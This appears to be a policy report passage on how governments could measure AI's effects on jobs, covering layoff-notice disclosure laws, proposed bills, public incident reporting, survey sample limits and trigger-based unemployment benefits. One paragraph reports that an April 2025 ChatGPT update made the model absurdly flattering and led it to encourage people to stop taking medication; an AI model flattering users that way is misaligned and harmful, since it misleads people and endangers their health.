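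If AI had contributed to the layoffs at just one in 20 of those New York companies, and all had reported accurately, the chance that none would have ticked the box is 0.95^160, or less than one in 3,000. It seems likelier that the companies did not want to report AI's role than that AI was hardly ever a cause. Telling investors that AI is saving money may raise a company's share price, but saying the same on a government form could lead the union to ask questions. Companies may therefore overstate AI's role in public and understate it to the state. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella quotes, also blames the lack of guidance on what counts.

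The AI disclosure box on New York's layoff notices would miss most of the economic change even if every employer filled it in honestly, because employers don't have to file a notice when they simply stop hiring. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) reports that a mass layoff requires a notice if it affects at least 25 full-time workers who make up at least a third of the site's workforce, or at least 250 workers regardless of their share.

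New York's legislature has since passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act. It would require listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many jobs and working hours they had cut or added because of AI, including vacant jobs they chose not to refill (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)). Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* puts the fine for a missing report at up to $500 a day, which the state can waive if the company files within 90 days of a warning.

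| Measure | What employers report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notice | Whether automation contributed | In force since March 2025 |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Whether layoffs are connected to AI | In force since October 2026 |
| California's SB 951 | Whether AI caused a mass layoff, relocation or closure | Signed in September; takes effect in July 2027 |
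| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Annual figures on jobs and hours | Passed in June; the governor's deadline is the end of the year |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Quarterly figures on layoffs, hires, retraining and unfilled posts | Before Congress |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff | Before Congress; Senate hearing in July |

Members of the House introduced their own version of the Clarity Act in June 2026. Any bill Congress has not passed by the end of its session in early January 2027 will lapse. California's law will at least produce a quarterly public summary, but Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves the size thresholds for notices unchanged.

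Nearly all of these measures rely on employers to identify what caused changes in their workforce. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a policy brief on six federal bills, questions whether anyone can do that reliably. An accounting firm that bought new software, lost a client and faced higher interest rates in the same year may not know why it hired fewer trainees.

A better approach is to ask employers only for facts and let researchers work out the causes. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, suggested two ways to do this at the July hearing on the PREPARE Act, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). The government could link firms' answers about their use of AI to their actual hiring and wages, and it could add each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already file. The PREPARE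 Act itself would add questions about AI to federal surveys and encourage companies to share data voluntarily. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a House discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, has similar provisions and also includes detailed employment forecasts for occupations sensitive to AI and a prize competition for forecasters.

Voluntary sharing is the easiest of these to pass and probably the least informative, since companies with awkward figures can withhold them. National Law Review mentions an alternative in which New York would work with AI developers instead of relying mainly on employers' reports. That would be faster and would avoid the tick-box problem, but developers can only supply data on how AI is used.

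### Reports from the public

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which people who use an AI product, or are affected by its decisions, report their bad experiences with it. An administrator, such as the developer, a charity or a hospital that uses the product, combines the reports and looks for patterns, having decided beforehand which kinds would lead to action. If clinicians reported errors in notes written by an AI, for example, a hospital might find that most involved medicines taken on a schedule, and warn its staff.

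The paper's main example comes from April 2025, when OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained online that it had become absurdly flattering and had encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Its own tests had missed the problem, but the complaints were funny or alarming enough to spread. Dai and colleagues want a system that would also catch complaints that would not attract as much attention.

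Such reports could reveal some forms of adaptation early. Nurses might report that an AI tool had created more paperwork, or job applicants that the same software had rejected them at every firm in town. Reports can also reveal new uses. Dai and colleagues describe how posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and companionship appear to have become much more common after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, which anyone reading the forum could have noticed at the time. But they say such posts cannot show how common the use was or what caused the growth. Reports would reveal even less about jobs that were never advertised, because a graduate who might have applied has had no bad experience with a product to report.

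### Why monitoring medicines is easier

One model for this proposal is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, through which American doctors and patients report illnesses that follow a vaccination. In 1998 the United States approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus in infants. Trials on about 10,000 vaccinated infants had found a few cases of a dangerous bowel obstruction, too few to distinguish from chance. By July 1999 the system had received reports of 15 cases. The government suspended its recommendation, further studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. The extra risk was roughly one case in 10,000 infants, too small for trials of that size to establish.

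This worked because the same baby received the vaccine and fell ill, so a doctor could see that the illness came a week after the vaccine. Officials could also compare the number of cases with the usual rate among infants of that age. With AI, the accounting firm uses the model, but the person affected is a graduate the firm has never met. Nobody knows the usual rate either, because trainee hiring rises and falls with the economy. The graduate may also lose out because a different firm that uses AI has taken the first firm's clients.

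Drug regulators can check whether a drug is causing harm by withdrawing it and seeing whether the harm stops. This check would often fail for AI models, because if Anthropic withdrew one, an accounting firm using it could switch to another company's model the next day.

### The smallest fall that surveys and payrolls could detect

Survey samples may be too small for statisticians to notice that an occupation is shrinking, whatever the cause. The American unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, which contacts about 60,000 households a month. About two-thirds now answer, which is roughly one American household in 3,300. An occupation of 500,000 people therefore contributes about 150 respondents.

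If *n* is the number of respondents and *ρ* is the correlation between one month's sampling error and the next month's, the smallest monthly fall that stands out from chance at the usual 95 per cent level is about

1.96 × √(2(1 − *ρ*) / *n*)

If the two samples were separate, *ρ* would be zero and the answer would be 23 per cent. But three-quarters of the households stay in the survey from one month to the next, so some of the error cancels out. Assuming *ρ* is 0.6, the answer is 14 per cent, which means about 70,000 of the 500,000 people would have to lose their jobs in a single month before the survey showed a clear signal.

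ADP's payroll data, which economists used to study young workers, cover about 4 million full-time employees a month, or roughly one in 40 American workers. The table uses the same formula and *ρ* for both sources, and assumes that a tenth of the workers in the occupation are aged 22 to 25.

| Group | Survey respondents | Smallest fall in the survey | Payroll records | Smallest fall in payrolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
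| Whole occupation (500,000) | 150 | 14% | 12,500 | 1.6% |
| Aged 22–25 (50,000) | 15 | 45% | 1,250 | 5% |

The survey would miss almost any realistic change among young workers in one occupation. Averaging a year of answers would help, but the smallest detectable fall across the whole occupation would still be about 10 per cent, and the evidence would arrive later. The payroll figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if ADP's clients were a random sample of employers. If ADP's clients include too many large firms, adding more records will not correct the error.

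Wage records would avoid both problems. American employers report nearly every employee's pay to their state each quarter for unemployment insurance, so the records are almost complete. Most states don't ask for the worker's occupation, though Alaska has for decades. If a state added occupation to these reports, it could count its junior accountants almost exactly, with a delay of a few months. The records would still leave out the self-employed, including many translators and illustrators.

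### Privacy, cost and delay

Using these existing records is also the best answer to the objection that monitoring costs too much. To detect a 5 per cent fall in the example occupation, the household survey would need about eight times as many households, or nearly half a million a month, and Americans are increasingly unwilling to answer. Adding an item to a payroll form costs far less, although a small employer may not know the right code for someone who does three jobs. As Stein and colleagues point out, companies that must pay for monitoring have little reason to do it well, which is an argument for public funding.

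Privacy is a harder problem, because people type medical worries and client secrets into chatbots, and a government that could link those conversations to tax records would know a great deal about its citizens. Researchers rarely need the conversations themselves. They could ask developers for totals, or ask users to donate their conversations. Denmark's statistics office let economists link workers' survey answers about chatbots to official records of their pay. Such systems usually withhold figures for very small groups, which protects people but hides the effects on small occupations, and no technical fix removes that trade-off. Commercial secrecy deserves less weight, because figures by industry need not identify a customer, and Stein and colleagues note that publishing some of them might attract useful competition.

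Even good evidence may arrive too late. Suppose a firm decides in January to leave its trainee posts empty. Under the Clarity Act, it would report the decision by the end of April, and the public would see the total by the end of May. Under New York's annual system, the state might not learn of the decision until the following March. By then the firm may have replaced its AI model several times, and the graduates it would have hired will have found other work or gone back to college.

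The delay matters less for helping people than for stopping a particular model. In August 2025 the payroll study reported a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. The finding came too late to help the class of 2023, but students who were then choosing a degree could still use it. Retraining programmes and colleges can also respond to a shortage of entry-level jobs without knowing whether AI caused it or which model was responsible, whereas a regulator would need to know both to fine a developer.

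### Resilience and responses agreed in advance

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put less effort into prediction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because firms and institutions adapt slowly. They consider forecasts of AI's dangers too uncertain to justify drastic policies, and want governments to aim instead for resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from unforeseen harm. Their proposals include monitoring, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger public institutions. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies, partly because relying on a few suppliers makes a society more fragile.

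In the labour market, resilience might mean training that prepares people for several occupations and benefits that workers can claim however they lost their jobs. These measures are useful even if job losses turn out to have little to do with AI. But the view that adaptation takes decades is itself a forecast, and past forecasters have been especially bad at predicting timing. If firms reorganise in five years instead of forty, schools and benefit offices will have to change faster than they usually do. Resilience also costs money before anyone knows how much is necessary. GovAI warns that governments could waste resources preparing for job losses that never come, or leave workers without support if they do.

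Agreeing on a response in advance lets a government spend money only when it is needed. Under a bill that Senator Ron Wyden proposed in October 2026, people out of work could claim benefits for up to 52 weeks, twice the usual length, after a sharp rise in unemployment (CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026)). Nobody would have to prove that AI caused the rise, and if a banking crisis caused it instead, the money would still go to people who had lost their jobs.

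However, the jobless rate is a poor trigger for responding to the harm that has appeared so far, because a shortfall in employment confined to young workers in some occupations barely moves it. American unemployment insurance also generally requires a record of past earnings, so a graduate who has never had a job would not qualify for the 52 weeks of benefits.

A trigger for junior hiring would need its own indicator, such as the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI compared with the number in other occupations. It could use the three levels that researchers proposed for monitoring large building projects. For illustration, a shortfall of 10 per cent might start an inquiry, 20 per cent might release money for apprenticeships, and 30 per cent might bring a subsidy for every firm that takes on a trainee. In the latest payroll figures, the shortfall is 19 per cent.

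Triggers can also go off by accident. Monthly tests of 100 stable occupations at the 95 per cent level should be expected to show a false fall in two or three of them each month. Requiring the fall to last for two or three quarters would remove most of these alarms but slow the response. Legislators would also have to choose the indicator carefully, because an employer that receives a subsidy for trainees has a reason to relabel existing junior staff as trainees. And they would have to commit the money before knowing which occupations, or whose voters, would receive it. That could make the bill harder to pass, but it also makes it harder for any one industry to lobby for a favourable threshold.
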